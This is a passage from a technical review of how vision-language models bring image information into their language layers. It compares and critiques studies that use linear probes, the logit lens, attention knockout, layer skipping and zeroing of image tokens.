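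The uncertainty about the layer may also help explain Gemma-3-4B's correlation of 0.47 before the point. Some of that correlation could come from layers 16 to 19, which count as "before" when the point is set at layer 20, although by the automatic rule the gap has already opened there. Calculating the correlation at every layer, instead of over two long stretches, would show whether it rises suddenly, which would support the idea of a single point, or gradually, which would count against it.

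Reading a layer off a curve also poses a statistical problem, because the layer may stand out by chance. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, a 2026 study of why models fail to combine facts they have, labels picking a peak from its own layer-by-layer curves exploratory, in contrast to nested selection, which chooses the layer on one part of the data and tests it on another. For the visual integration point, a nested test would fix the layer on some questions, then check on fresh ones that the gap is near zero before that layer and clearly positive after it. Agreement between benchmarks partly substitutes for such a test, since a layer that appeared by chance on MME would be unlikely to reappear on MMBench.

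### Removing the image changes the task

Removing the image also has side effects, such as shortening the prompt. Comparing the two groups of questions cancels these effects only if they are equally large in both groups, and there is reason to doubt that they are.

"Is Kobe Bryant a basketball player?" makes sense without a photo, but a question about the title of "this artwork" does not. The model may detect that the image is missing and begin to generate a reply that says so, which would alter the last token's hidden state for a reason unrelated to what the artwork looks like. This would happen mainly with vision-dependent questions, so the subtraction would not remove it from the gap. The commonsense control has the same weakness, because all of its vision-independent questions make sense without a picture. This objection is an inference, not a measured effect, but it is easy to test by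 replacing the missing image with a plain grey one or an unrelated photo, which would keep the length and format of the prompt the same.

A related method shows how much the baseline can matter. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) ranks layers by how well their attention is likely to locate the object that a question asks about, and uses a grey image to correct the ranking. Without the correction, layer 0 ranked first for InternVL3-1B, and the method failed on that model. Ranking layers only by how much attention the image receives put layer 0 first in five models. The study measures attention rather than the distance between hidden states, so its results don't carry over directly, but they are a reason not to trust a layer number that comes from only one baseline.

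### The logit-lens result

Long and colleagues also measured the difference between the runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in other ways. Euclidean distance worked about as well as cosine distance, with correlations of 0.71 on VLind-Bench and 0.66 on ViLP. The logit lens gave a very different result.

When they compared the word probabilities from the two runs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the correlation with correct answers fell to −0.17 on VLind-Bench and 0.29 on ViLP. That divergence has no upper limit, so a few extreme layers could have dominated the average and lowered the correlation. This is unlikely, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is similar but has an upper limit, gave −0.23 and 0.29.

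Their own explanation is that the output layer filters the hidden states, keeping what matters for choosing the next word, and can hide differences that matter at an intermediate stage. This is plausible, particularly since the output layer was trained on final hidden states and may give poor readings from earlier ones.

Much of the measured difference may never affect the answer. The output layer is more sensitive to some directions in a hidden state than to others, but a change in a direction it hardly responds to still counts fully towards the cosine distance. Later layers may or may not turn such a change into a different answer. The strong correlation with correct answers suggests that at least some of the difference is relevant, but it cannot show how much.

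The failure matters because Long and colleagues describe the point as the layer where visual information begins to influence the model's answer, which requires more than a change in the hidden state. If the influence does not yet appear in the word probabilities, the claim depends on what later layers do with that change.

### One layer for every kind of question?

The main evidence that this layer is a property of the model is that it is similar across benchmarks. However, none of the six benchmarks focuses on reading text in images, a task where models seem to keep using the image until later layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that a small model attended to the image mainly in the early layers on a test of three-dimensional scenes, but that its attention to the image stayed high through the middle and deep layers on a test of reading text.

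*Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) found a similar shift with a method that picks, for each question, the layer where the model best locates the relevant part of the image. On POPE, whose questions are about whether an object is present, the method overwhelmingly picked layer 14. On TextVQA and A-OKVQA, whose questions often require reading or outside knowledge, it picked later layers more often, although layer 14 was still the most common choice on TextVQA.

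These findings don't refute a fixed integration point, because a model could start using the image at the same layer for every question and continue for longer on the harder ones. But Long and colleagues plot averages over whole benchmarks, and an average can have a stable starting layer even if the starting layer varies widely between questions. If half the questions in a set begin to diverge at layer 14 and half at layer 20, the average gap starts to open at layer 14, and a second set with the same mixture will give the same result.

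Other researchers have not settled on the visual integration point as a standard. *Ego* (2026), which appeared about six months after the first version of the paper, states that no established method exists for finding a particular model's vision-relevant layers. It uses its own procedure, which ranks layers by how closely the most important image patches match the outline of the object the model is describing. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or direct critique of the layers in the table.

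## What can be read from each layer?

To find out what the image has added to the last token's hidden state, researchers try to read specific facts from each layer with a linear probe or the logit lens. Comparing runs with and without the image does not show what was added.

### Linear probes and the logit lens

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 12 contains the colour of a fruit. The researcher runs the model on many photos, saves the last token's hidden state h after layer 12, and labels each one with the right colour. A linear probe then learns to convert h into a probability for each colour c:

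p(c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σₖ exp(w_k · h + b_k)

Training changes only the probe's weights w and b, not the vision-language model. If the probe then gets 90% of new photos right, where guessing would get 25%, the colour is readable after layer 12. A failed probe is harder to interpret because each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so the probe can miss information that the layer holds in a more complicated form.

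The logit lens needs no training, since it applies the model's own output matrix W to the hidden state:

p(word | h) = softmax(W h)

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an unsupervised version of a linear probe. The logit lens works only if the hidden state is already in a form that the output matrix can decode, so it tends to fail in early layers.

Neither method shows that the model uses the information a researcher can read. For example, a hidden state might consist of two numbers, the second of which is 1 for a green banana and −1 for a yellow one. A probe can read the colour perfectly, but if no later layer uses the second number, the model gives the same answer for both bananas. This can happen because the probe is trained to find colour information, and the later layers have their own weights.

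### Dog breeds under changing questions

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, used probes to divide the layers into stages. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B photos of dogs, each with the same question, "Does this image show an animal?", and an instruction to answer yes or no. They kept only the photos for which the model confidently answered "yes". For each of the 32 layers, they then trained a probe to predict the dog's breed from the last token's hidden state.

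They chose breeds because the task is hard enough for small changes in the hidden state to affect accuracy. They asked the same question about every photo, so the wording gave the probes no clues to the breed. The correct answer is "yes" whatever the breed, so the probes track image information that the model does not need to answer the question.

Yu and Lee then tested the same probes on new photos while changing the question in three ways:

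- **Rewording.** They replaced "image" with "picture", or "show" with "feature". The meaning and the answer stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the wording. Yu and Lee take such a loss as a sign that the layer is combining the image with the text.
- **Negation.** They replaced "animal" with an unrelated word such as "plane", which makes the right answer "no". This changes both what the model has to check and what it has to answer.
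- **Reformatting.** They asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. The model has the same thing to check and only the form of the answer changes, which should separate reaching a decision from putting it into words.

For each comparison, they kept only photos for which the model gave the expected answer to both versions of the question.

In layers 1–4, rewording or negating the questions made little difference to the probes' accuracy. In the middle layers, even small changes of wording lowered accuracy, by about 40% at layer 13 when "show" was replaced with "feature". From around layer 14, accuracy recovered for the reworded questions but stayed low for the negated ones. With the 1-or-0 format, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell. Yu and Lee suggest that the two formats share the same reasoning up to layer 15, after which the hidden states increasingly reflect the word the model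 is about to produce.

The table gives the resulting stages, along with those for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the image | 1–4 | 1 |
| Combining it with the wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Working out the answer | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Putting the answer into the requested form | 16–32 | 21–28 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL both finish combining image and wording at around layer 10 or 11, but the answer stage takes up far more layers in Qwen2-VL. It ends at a relative depth of 0.71 in Qwen2-VL and 0.47 in LLaVA-1.5. A third model, LLaVA-NeXT with a Llama 3 language model, closely resembled LLaVA-1.5 despite having about four times as many image tokens.

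The boundaries are approximate. Yu and Lee's own introduction extends LLaVA-1.5's combining stage to layer 13, and the 40% drop at that layer suggests that wording still matters a lot there.

The visual integration point may mark different events in different models. Long and colleagues put it at layer 9 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where Yu and Lee's model is still combining image and wording. They put it at layer 18 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the closely related Qwen2-VL, layer 18 is late in the stage of working out the answer. This comparison assumes that the two Qwen models behave alike.

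### Integration or just a shift?

Yu and Lee never retrained their probes on the reworded questions, so accuracy could drop simply because the new wording shifted the hidden states. Suppose that along one direction in the hidden state, terriers sit at −1 and spaniels at 1, and the probe draws its boundary at 0. If a new wording adds 3 to every value, terriers move to 2 and spaniels to 4. The probe then labels every dog a spaniel, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The breeds are still as far apart as before, and a new probe with its boundary at 3 would classify every dog correctly.

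If a layer combines the image with the question, the effect of changing the photo should depend on the question. A uniform shift does not show this, because it leaves the difference between any two photos unchanged. The shift could arise because the last token attends to the word "feature", regardless of the image. Retraining the probes on reworded questions, or subtracting the average shift, would show which explanation is right.

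Without that check, the drop that begins at layer 5 shows only that the question's wording affects the last token, not that image and text have merged. Likewise, accuracy could be stable in layers 1–4 only because the changed word has not yet had much effect on the last token.

The evidence about the later layers is better. Rewording and negation each change a single word, but after layer 14 accuracy recovers only when the answer is still "yes". Accuracy also falls when the answer changes from "yes" to "1". Even if both losses are shifts, they depend on the coming answer, as one would expect if the late layers prepare the output.

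### When the answer becomes readable

Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, looked for the layers where hidden states reflect what a picture shows. They took photos from seven collections, such as sets of foods, flowers and scenes, and asked models to pick the right class from ten options. For each photo, they found the 30 others with the most similar last-token hidden states and counted how many belonged to the same class:

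overlap = (1 / 30n) × Σᵢ (same-class photos among the 30 nearest to photo i)

Here n is the number of photos. With ten equal-sized classes, a random arrangement gives an overlap of about 0.1, and perfect grouping gives 1. The researchers shuffled the answer letters, so "dog" might be option A for one photo and option B for another. A high overlap therefore means that the hidden states group by what the photos show rather than by the letter of the correct answer.

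The overlap rose through the early layers to a peak of about 0.9, near layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (relative depth about 0.4), layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (about 0.6) and layer 16 in InternVL2-8B (about 0.5). The overlap then fell below 0.4 in later layers as the hidden states regrouped by answer letter. This result agrees with Yu and Lee's finding that the last layers reflect the form of the answer, and it doesn't depend on a probe that might no longer be valid.

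Palacios and colleagues also trained linear probes to pick the right answer on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The probes' accuracy levelled off near the full model's at around layers 14, 20 and 16 in the same three models. The logit lens, which uses the model's own output matrix, reached similar accuracy only several layers later. This delay may be why total visual integration failed when Long and colleagues computed it from word probabilities.

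Some of that readable answer comes from the text rather than the image. On ScienceQA, one of the four benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 67.8% with the image and 64.3% without it, so a probe could nearly match the model using text alone. The image matters far more on MMBench, where the model scores 64.5 with it and 19.5 without it. Training a second set of probes on runs without the image, and subtracting their accuracy from that of the first set, would show how much the image adds at each layer.

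The same gap between a probe and the output matrix affects a test by Song, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* They computed Qwen2.5-VL's answers to visual questions from its intermediate layers. Accuracy was close to zero before layer 18 and then rose notably. They conclude that the model has not fused the image with the text before that layer. Long and colleagues also chose layer 18 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the two results appear to support each other.

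However, a model that only lacked the image should score above zero, because it could still guess. Palacios and colleagues tested seven other models without the image on VQAv2, one of the question sets in Song and colleagues' study, and they scored 39–43%. Near-zero accuracy suggests that the early layers cannot yet produce any usable answer, even one based on the language prior. Layer 18 may therefore be where answers take a form that the output matrix can decode, and the image information could have arrived well before. Running the early-output test on text-only questions would help settle this.

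### Splitting up the information

Probes show whether a fact is readable, but not whether it is held in the image tokens, the question tokens or both. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure this in LLaVA-1.5-7B. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all image tokens into one vector and those of all question tokens into another. They then estimated how much the two vectors reveal about the answer, and split the total into four parts:

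total = shared + image-only + text-only + joint

Shared information can be read from either the image tokens or the question tokens. Image-only information can be read only from the image tokens, and text-only information only from the question tokens. Joint information can be read only from the two combined. For example, if a lamp is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, a person must know the positions of both switches to tell whether the lamp is on.

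"Text-only" information can be read from the text tokens but not from the averaged image tokens, even if it came from the image. For example, a banana's greenness counts as text-only if it has passed from the image to the word "banana" in the question and can no longer be read from the averaged image tokens.

Across six types of question, image-only information peaked at layer 0 or 1 and then declined. Text-only information dipped around layer 13 and rose sharply from about layer 19. It made up roughly 82% of the total at the final layer, though its share ranged from 48% to 97% between question types. Joint information stayed small. The abstract gives its share as below 2%, but the paper's final-layer figures imply between 2.5% and 11%. LLaVA-1.6-7B gave very similar curves.

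Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates image information into the question tokens and then does most of its reasoning there. They tested this in LLaVA-1.6-7B with attention knockout, aiming to block the flow of information from the image tokens to the question tokens in all 32 layers. They predicted that image-only information would rise because it could not reach the question tokens, and that joint and total information would rise as the model compensated. The table shows the changes at the final layer.

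| Question type | Text-only | Image-only | Joint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a relation | +7.7% | +18.1% | +25.9% | +8.6% |
| Choose an object by logic | +3.8% | +7.7% | +9.8% | +4.1% |
| Query an attribute | +9.5% | 0% | +25.2% | +10.0% |
| Compare attributes | −0.4% | −86.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% |
| Choose an attribute | −3.3% | +6.0% | −5.0% | −2.1% |
| Choose a category | −2.7% | +4.5% | −3.9% | −0.9% |

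All three predictions held for only two of the six question types. The text-only column is a bigger problem for the translation account. Cutting the question tokens off from the image changed the text-only information by less than 10% in every case, and increased it for half the question types. If that information were mostly translated from the image, the cut should have removed most of it. Much of it may come from the question itself, since a question that offers a choice between "red" and "blue" already narrows down the answer.

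The block may also have had no effect. Read literally, the paper's formula stops image tokens from attending to question tokens, which the causal mask already prevents. If the block was implemented as written, the changes in the table are noise from estimating the quantities twice.

The estimates also have problems. The paper defines shared information as the smaller of the amounts that the two vectors reveal separately, and subtracts it from each to get the image-only and text-only parts. One of these parts must then be zero, yet both are above zero at the final layer for five of the six question types. The actual calculation must have been different, perhaps adding up results over many dimensions. The totals average about 22 bits, although a choice between two equally likely answers amounts to one bit. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and trust the trends more.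 The late rise in text-only information is one of these trends, but because the knockout result is so unclear, it is weak evidence about when image information reaches the question.

### What the image tokens contain

Yu and Lee, and Palacios and colleagues, probed the last token, but a fact can be easy to read at one token and almost absent at another. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, showed this for text by changing one word in a caption. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a probe at the changed word's own tokens identified the word with accuracy at least 86 percentage points above chance. At the last token, the margin was 14 points for colours and 12 for spatial relations. This result is a reason to test image tokens separately, but it doesn't show how image information behaves, because Garg and Shani edited only captions.

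In an early study, Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5. They used 170 photos with one large object each and measured the share of the object's patches that decoded to its name. At the best layer for each photo, this share averaged 23.7%. That layer was usually late, averaging 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was only 6.5%. The test is strict because it counts a sweater patch as a miss if it decodes to part of "diamond", the sweater's pattern.

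The late peak seemed to mean that image tokens become language-like only gradually. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders had learned these features from text, and each feature came with a description, such as a topic or type of object. The researchers connected CLIP to a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, and trained only the connector, so the language model had never adapted to images.

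If an image token resembles text, the autoencoder should rebuild its hidden state accurately from a few features, and the descriptions of those features should match the picture. Both were true from around layer 18 of 26. The method uses a separate dictionary for each layer, which avoids the logit lens's weakness in early layers.

Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens are readable at much earlier layers when they are compared with the hidden states of words in captions. They ran about three million picture captions through each language model and stored the words' hidden states at several layers. For each image token, they then found the five words with the most similar stored states, from any layer. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five matched the picture, and its judgements agreed substantially with people's.

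On average over 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens had a matching word, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Even at the input, image tokens were often closest to text from the middle of the language model, around layers 8 to 16. This probably explains the late match that Venhoff and colleagues found. They compared image tokens at each layer with text features from the same layer, so image tokens that already resembled layer-8 text would have matched poorly at layer 1.

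*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence of an early match, in Gemma 3. The study took the hidden-state direction for a word such as "Jupiter" and optimised an image so that its hidden state pointed the same way. At layer 1, more than half of the images for animals, activities and seasons had recognisable features of the concept. So image content can be meaningful in early layers even when the logit lens peaks late.

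### Image content that the answer ignores

With Krojer and colleagues' method, image tokens also stay readable up to the last layers. In the nine models they trained, the share of image tokens with a matching word was mostly between 60% and 85% at every layer. Some ready-made models appeared to become less readable at certain layers. In a November 2026 update, the researchers traced the largest drops to a few stored words that were the closest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture. After they corrected for this, about 50–80% of image tokens were readable at all layers.

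Yet the late image tokens seem to contribute little to the answer, since both Palacios and colleagues and Song and colleagues found that models could work without them in most late layers. Together, these results suggest that a green banana's colour can still be read from the image tokens long after the model has stopped using them. This is an inference from separate experiments, and Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content they could read affects the model's answers.

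Neo and colleagues used the logit lens on background image tokens and sometimes found numbers that seemed to be the count of objects in the photo. Removing those tokens did not change the model's description of the photo. The numbers also reappeared in the logit lens after the removal, so they may be a by-product of the language model's processing.

The last token can also hold image content that the answer doesn't depend on, such as the dog's breed in Yu and Lee's experiment. It can even hold information that the question asks for without the model using it, as in the rendered scenes, where a probe could read depth but the model often got it wrong.

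## What happens when the image is removed at a given layer?

A probe can show that a layer's hidden states contain the banana's colour, but not that the answer depends on it. To test whether it does, researchers remove the image at some layers but not others and check whether the model still answers "Green". They do this in several ways, and some of the disagreement between studies comes from comparing results that measure different things.

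### Blocking, skipping and zeroing

Attention knockout uses the causal mask M, which already stops each token from attending to later ones. The researcher chooses target tokens, which lose access, and source tokens, which the targets can no longer attend to. At the chosen layers, the mask becomes

M(i, j) = −∞ if j comes after i, or if i is a target and j is a source; otherwise 0

To hide the banana photo from the question, the researcher makes the question tokens (the targets) give no attention weight to the 576 image tokens (the sources). The image tokens stay intact, and the last token can still attend to them.

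A knockout also increases the attention a token gives to the rest of the input, because its attention weights always add up to 1. If the last token gives 0.3 of its weight to the image, 0.5 to the question and 0.2 to everything else, blocking the image raises the other two shares to 0.71 and 0.29. Some of the damage may therefore come from this shift rather than from the missing image.

Blocking the image at a single layer often has little effect, because a token can collect at layer 11 what it missed at layer 10. Most studies therefore block a window of consecutive layers, measure the effect, move the window up by one layer and repeat. With a window of nine layers, the result for layer 10 comes from blocking layers 6 to 14. Widening the window makes the effect clearer but locates it less precisely.

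Many studies measure the damage as the relative change in the probability of the original answer, from p₁ without the block to p₂ with it:

change = 100% × (p₂ − p₁) / p₁

If the probability of "Green" falls from 0.90 to 0.54, the change is −40%. The model still answers "Green", because no other word can have a probability above 0.46. These percentages can therefore be large even when accuracy has hardly changed.

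Palacios and colleagues also used layer skipping, in which the image tokens pass through a range of layers unchanged. The text tokens can't attend to them within that range but can again afterwards. If skipping some layers harms the answer and a knockout at the same layers does not, those layers must be processing the image without yet passing it to the text.

Song and colleagues instead set the image tokens' hidden states to zero at one layer. This is the most drastic method because it erases everything they have accumulated.

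Of the three methods, a knockout is the most precise, but it can leave indirect routes open. When Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the question, accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%, because the question's content had already spread to punctuation and other tokens in between. They describe a knockout as a measure of what direct access adds to the information available through indirect routes.

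### Two drops in LLaVA

Much of the later work builds on knockout experiments that Zhang and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of question from GQA, a set of questions about everyday photos. Some questions offered a choice, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" Others asked where something was, what two things had in common or whether certain objects were present. There were about 920 questions per type, and the models answered nearly all of them correctly. Each knockout covered nine layers at a time.

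The table shows their main results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, numbered from 0.

| Tokens that lose access | What they can no longer attend to | Layers with the largest effect | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question tokens | Image tokens | 0–4 | About −60% on average |
| Question tokens | Image tokens | Around 10 | About −21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
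| Last token | Question tokens | Middle layers | Up to about −30% |
| Last token | Image tokens | None | Negligible, except for a slight effect on one question type |

Zhang and colleagues divided the image tokens into those covering the objects the question asked about and all the others, to find out what information was reaching the question tokens. Blocking the other tokens accounted for most of the drop at layers 0–4, while blocking the object tokens accounted for most of it around layer 10.

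They conclude that general information about the picture reaches the question tokens in the lower layers, and details of the relevant objects follow a little later. The combined information then moves from the question tokens to the last token in the middle layers. On this account, the word "banana" in the question would carry information about the general scene by about layer 4 and about the banana's greenness around layer 10, before either reaches the last token. The logit lens results fit this order, since the correct answer's probability at the last token rose from near zero to 20–70% only around the middle layers.

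The pattern is fairly robust. In the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues report both drops for windows of 1 to 15 layers, although they merge as the window widens. They found similar results in the other three models and on two sets of questions that require outside knowledge.

The "general impression" interpretation is less well supported than the two drops. Background tokens usually far outnumber object tokens, so blocking them removes much more of what the question tokens attend to and shifts the remaining attention weights more. This could hurt performance in the lowest layers regardless of what the background shows. Blocking equal numbers of object and background tokens would help distinguish the two explanations.

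In another appendix experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave LLaVA's original language model, which had never been trained on images, detailed captions instead of photos. The question's content again reached the last token mainly in the middle layers, which suggests that the timing of this step comes from the language model and has little to do with images. This matters for the visual integration point because Long and colleagues measure a change in the last token at those layers, and that change may partly reflect how the model answers any question. Unlike with images, the last token drew directly on the captions in the lower layers.

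The formula for Wu and colleagues' knockout appeared to block a connection that the causal mask already blocks. Zhang and colleagues' formula has its indices reversed in the same way, but their knockouts had large effects, so their code must have blocked the right connection. The formula in Wu and colleagues' paper may also be just a misprint.

### Does the last token use the image directly?

Two other early studies found that direct access to the image matters more than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest.

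Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" and started its reply with "It is a", so that the next word would name the object. They blocked the last token from attending to the object's image tokens and their immediate neighbours. The model kept 100% of its original performance when this attention was blocked in layers 1–10, 90% in layers 11–20 and 82% in layers 15–24. Blocking it in every layer reduced performance to 67% of the original.

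The last token takes some object information directly from the image, mostly in the middle-to-late layers, but most answers stayed correct without that direct connection. When Neo and colleagues instead replaced the same group of image tokens with an average token before the first layer, the model got 87% of its previously correct answers wrong. Replacing 40 random tokens changed none of those answers. So for most questions, the object's identity must also have been able to reach the answer through other tokens.

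The type of question may explain the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results. "What is on the bed?" doesn't name the object, whereas a question about whether a door is wood or metal names both the object and the possible answers. Zhang and colleagues saw a slight direct effect only for open questions about an object's position. The studies also differ in how the reply begins, and with 100 questions, the gap between 82% and 90% is only a few answers.

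In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) studied longer answers by asking InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, to "describe the image" for 80 photos. A language model compared the objects in each new description with those in the original and gave an F1 score, which falls when the new description omits or invents objects.

When the words of the description couldn't attend to the image at any layer, the score was 0.4. The model could still name the main objects, because the prompt's tokens attended to the image and carried a summary of it. But it lost the details. It described a man's white service cap as black, and in a photo of pigeons it missed the bagel that one of them was standing on.

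When the prompt's tokens couldn't attend to the image, the score was zero, even though the words of the description could still attend to it. Kaduri and colleagues take this as evidence that the summary in the prompt's tokens is essential. However, the model typically replied with an apology that it couldn't describe images. It may not have detected the image at all, in which case the result is only weak evidence about where the details come from.

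In their layer-by-layer tests, blocking the image from layer 40 onwards hardly changed the descriptions. Making it available only at layers 20–40, about a quarter of the stack, gave scores of 0.75–0.81. These scores are close to the practical maximum of about 0.8, because the judge's lists of objects vary even for near-identical descriptions.

### How long can the model do without the image?

Palacios and colleagues tested how many of the lowest layers could do without the image, using six benchmarks. They rescaled the scores so that 1 is the normal model and 0 is the model with no image at any layer:

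rescaled score = (score − score without image) / (normal score − score without image)

For example, if a model scores 65 with the image and 20 without it, a rescaled score of 0.9 corresponds to 60.5.

Skipping the first six layers for image tokens left the rescaled score above 0.9 in all the models shown. The score fell to the no-image level only when the skipped layers reached about halfway up the stack. When the image was removed from a sliding window of five layers, the damage was greatest near layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. Removing it from the first or last five layers made no difference.

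This seems to contradict the 60% drop that Zhang and colleagues found at layers 0–4. Their main results are for the larger LLaVA-1.5, but they say the 7B model behaves similarly. Window width explains part of the conflict, since a nine-layer window centred on layer 4 extends to layer 8, where Palacios and colleagues also found damage. It can't explain all of it, because the early drop also appeared with narrower windows.

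The rest probably comes from what each group measured. Palacios and colleagues counted only the answers, and an answer's probability can fall a lot without the answer changing. If so, the lowest layers raise the probability of LLaVA's answer, but the model can still get the information it needs from the image a few layers later. Measuring probability and accuracy in the same runs would test this explanation.

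Palacios and colleagues also compared skipping layers for the image tokens with knockout, which blocks the text's access to those tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two did similar damage at similar layers, so the model seems to process the image and pass it to the text at the same time. In LLaVA-OneVision, knockout at layers 6–12 had no effect, but skipping those layers did great damage. The model was still processing the image in those layers, before the text needed access to it, which knockout alone would not have shown.

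Newer knockout experiments also point to the early to middle layers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked all later tokens from attending to an object's image tokens, four layers at a time. In LLaVA models, blocking attention in the early to middle layers hurt performance, while blocking it in higher layers made little difference. The paper concludes that the models gather information about an object over several layers.

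*Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) tested 14 models, including recent ones, on prompts that asked several questions about one image. It blocked the earlier questions from attending to the image, then checked whether the model could still answer a later question that the earlier ones had helped with. In 12 models, blocking attention did the most damage in a window of layers centred at a relative depth between 0.30 and 0.64. Blocking it in the deep layers lowered performance by at most 5%.

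The table compares the most important layers in these studies, in order of relative depth.

| Model | Most important layers | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 5–10 of 35 | 0.14–0.29 | *Read Together, Answer Apart* |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Near 8 of 32 | 0.25 | Palacios and colleagues |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0–6 and 12–18 of 40 | 0–0.15 and 0.30–0.45 | *Read Together, Answer Apart* |
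| InternVL2-76B | 20–40 of 80 | 0.25–0.50 | Kaduri and colleagues |
| InternVL2-8B | Near 12 of 32 | 0.38 | Palacios and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-12B | 16–23 of 48 | 0.33–0.48 | *Read Together, Answer Apart* |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | Near 16 of 36 | 0.44 | Palacios and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35–45 of 64 | 0.55–0.70 | *Read Together, Answer Apart* |

The location depends on the model, as Long and colleagues hold. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most damaging window is next to layer 9, their visual integration point. But the two methods locate different events. A sliding window shows where losing the image does the most harm, which may be well above the layer where the model starts to use it. Every window also covers several layers, so these results don't show whether a single layer or a band of layers is decisive.

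Some experiments produce layer-by-layer curves without varying the layer of the intervention. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, asked two models to choose between two descriptions of a video. They blocked parts of the prompt from attending to the video at all layers at once, then used the logit lens to track the two descriptions' probabilities from layer to layer. They found that the models take in the video mainly while processing the answer options, and that nouns are especially important. Their method can show which words depend on the video, but not the layers at which information from the video reaches those words.

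### Zeroing and the "review" layer

Song and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks while zeroing the image tokens at one layer at a time. Accuracy collapsed at certain shallow layers, which they call fusion layers. From around layers 18–20, zeroing made little difference. In LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and two other models, accuracy dropped again at one late layer, around layer 29. They call this late layer a "review" layer and compare its role to a person glancing back at a picture before answering.

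This interpretation depends on whether the image comes back after the zeroed layer. Song and colleagues don't explicitly say whether it does, but they describe each layer as passing its hidden states to the next and mention no step that restores the image tokens. If there is no such step, zeroing at layer 10 also removes the image from every later layer. The image tokens can't recover the content from the question, because it comes after them and the causal mask blocks it, or from the system prompt before them, which contains none of that content.

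A drop in accuracy when the image tokens are removed at layer 10 would mean that the model still needs them at that layer or later, not that it combines image and text at layer 10. The stable accuracy when they are removed after layers 18–20 is easier to interpret, because by then the text tokens already contain the image information needed for the answer.

If zeroing the image at one layer also removes it from all later layers, the results are hard to reconcile with layer 29 being a review layer, where the model uses the image again. Zeroing at layer 25 should then do at least as much harm as zeroing at layer 29, but it did little. The same reasoning applies to any fusion layer where zeroing does more damage than it does a layer or two earlier.

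Restoring the image after each zeroed layer would remove this contradiction, but then other methods should also detect the review. Palacios and colleagues found no loss when they removed the image from the last layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The late drop may instead be a side effect of setting the image tokens to zero. In LLaVA's language model, a zero vector has a match score of 0 with every token, and exp(0) is 1, so zeroed image tokens still take up attention weight at the next attention step while contributing nothing. If the exponentials for the text tokens add up to 64, the 576 zeroed tokens take 576 / 640, or 90%, of the weight, and the text tokens receive only a tenth of what they would otherwise get from each other. This would do the most harm at layers where the text tokens depend heavily on one another, whether or not those layers use the image. This explanation is inferred from the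 arithmetic of attention, and a knockout at layer 29 with the same models and benchmarks would test it.

Song and colleagues also point out that in the LLaVA models, the pattern of attention to the image differs more from the final layer's pattern at layer 29 than at the layers just before it. This shows that the attention changes, but not that the answer depends on the change.

### Attention weights are weak evidence

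Attention weights can be measured without intervening on the model, but knockouts show that they can be badly misleading about where the model uses the image. Even if the last token gives half its weight to the image at some layer, the model may not be using the image there.

In InternVL2-76B, Kaduri and colleagues found that the words of the description attended to the image most strongly in layers 0–5, with only a moderate rise at layers 20–40. Yet the model described the photos almost as well as usual when it had access to the image only at layers 20–40.

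Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, studied Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that takes video and sound. The last token's attention to the video fades through most of the 36 layers, then jumps at layer 31 and stays high to the end. When they blocked the last token from attending to the video from layer 31 on, accuracy stayed at 42.24%. Blocking all text tokens from attending to either video or sound raised it to 42.52%.

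The jump came from a few video tokens, generally the first in each frame, with unusually large hidden states. Such tokens, called "attention sinks", receive a lot of attention weight whatever they contain. These video tokens had the same extreme values in the same hidden dimensions as a sink in the system prompt, which contains no video.

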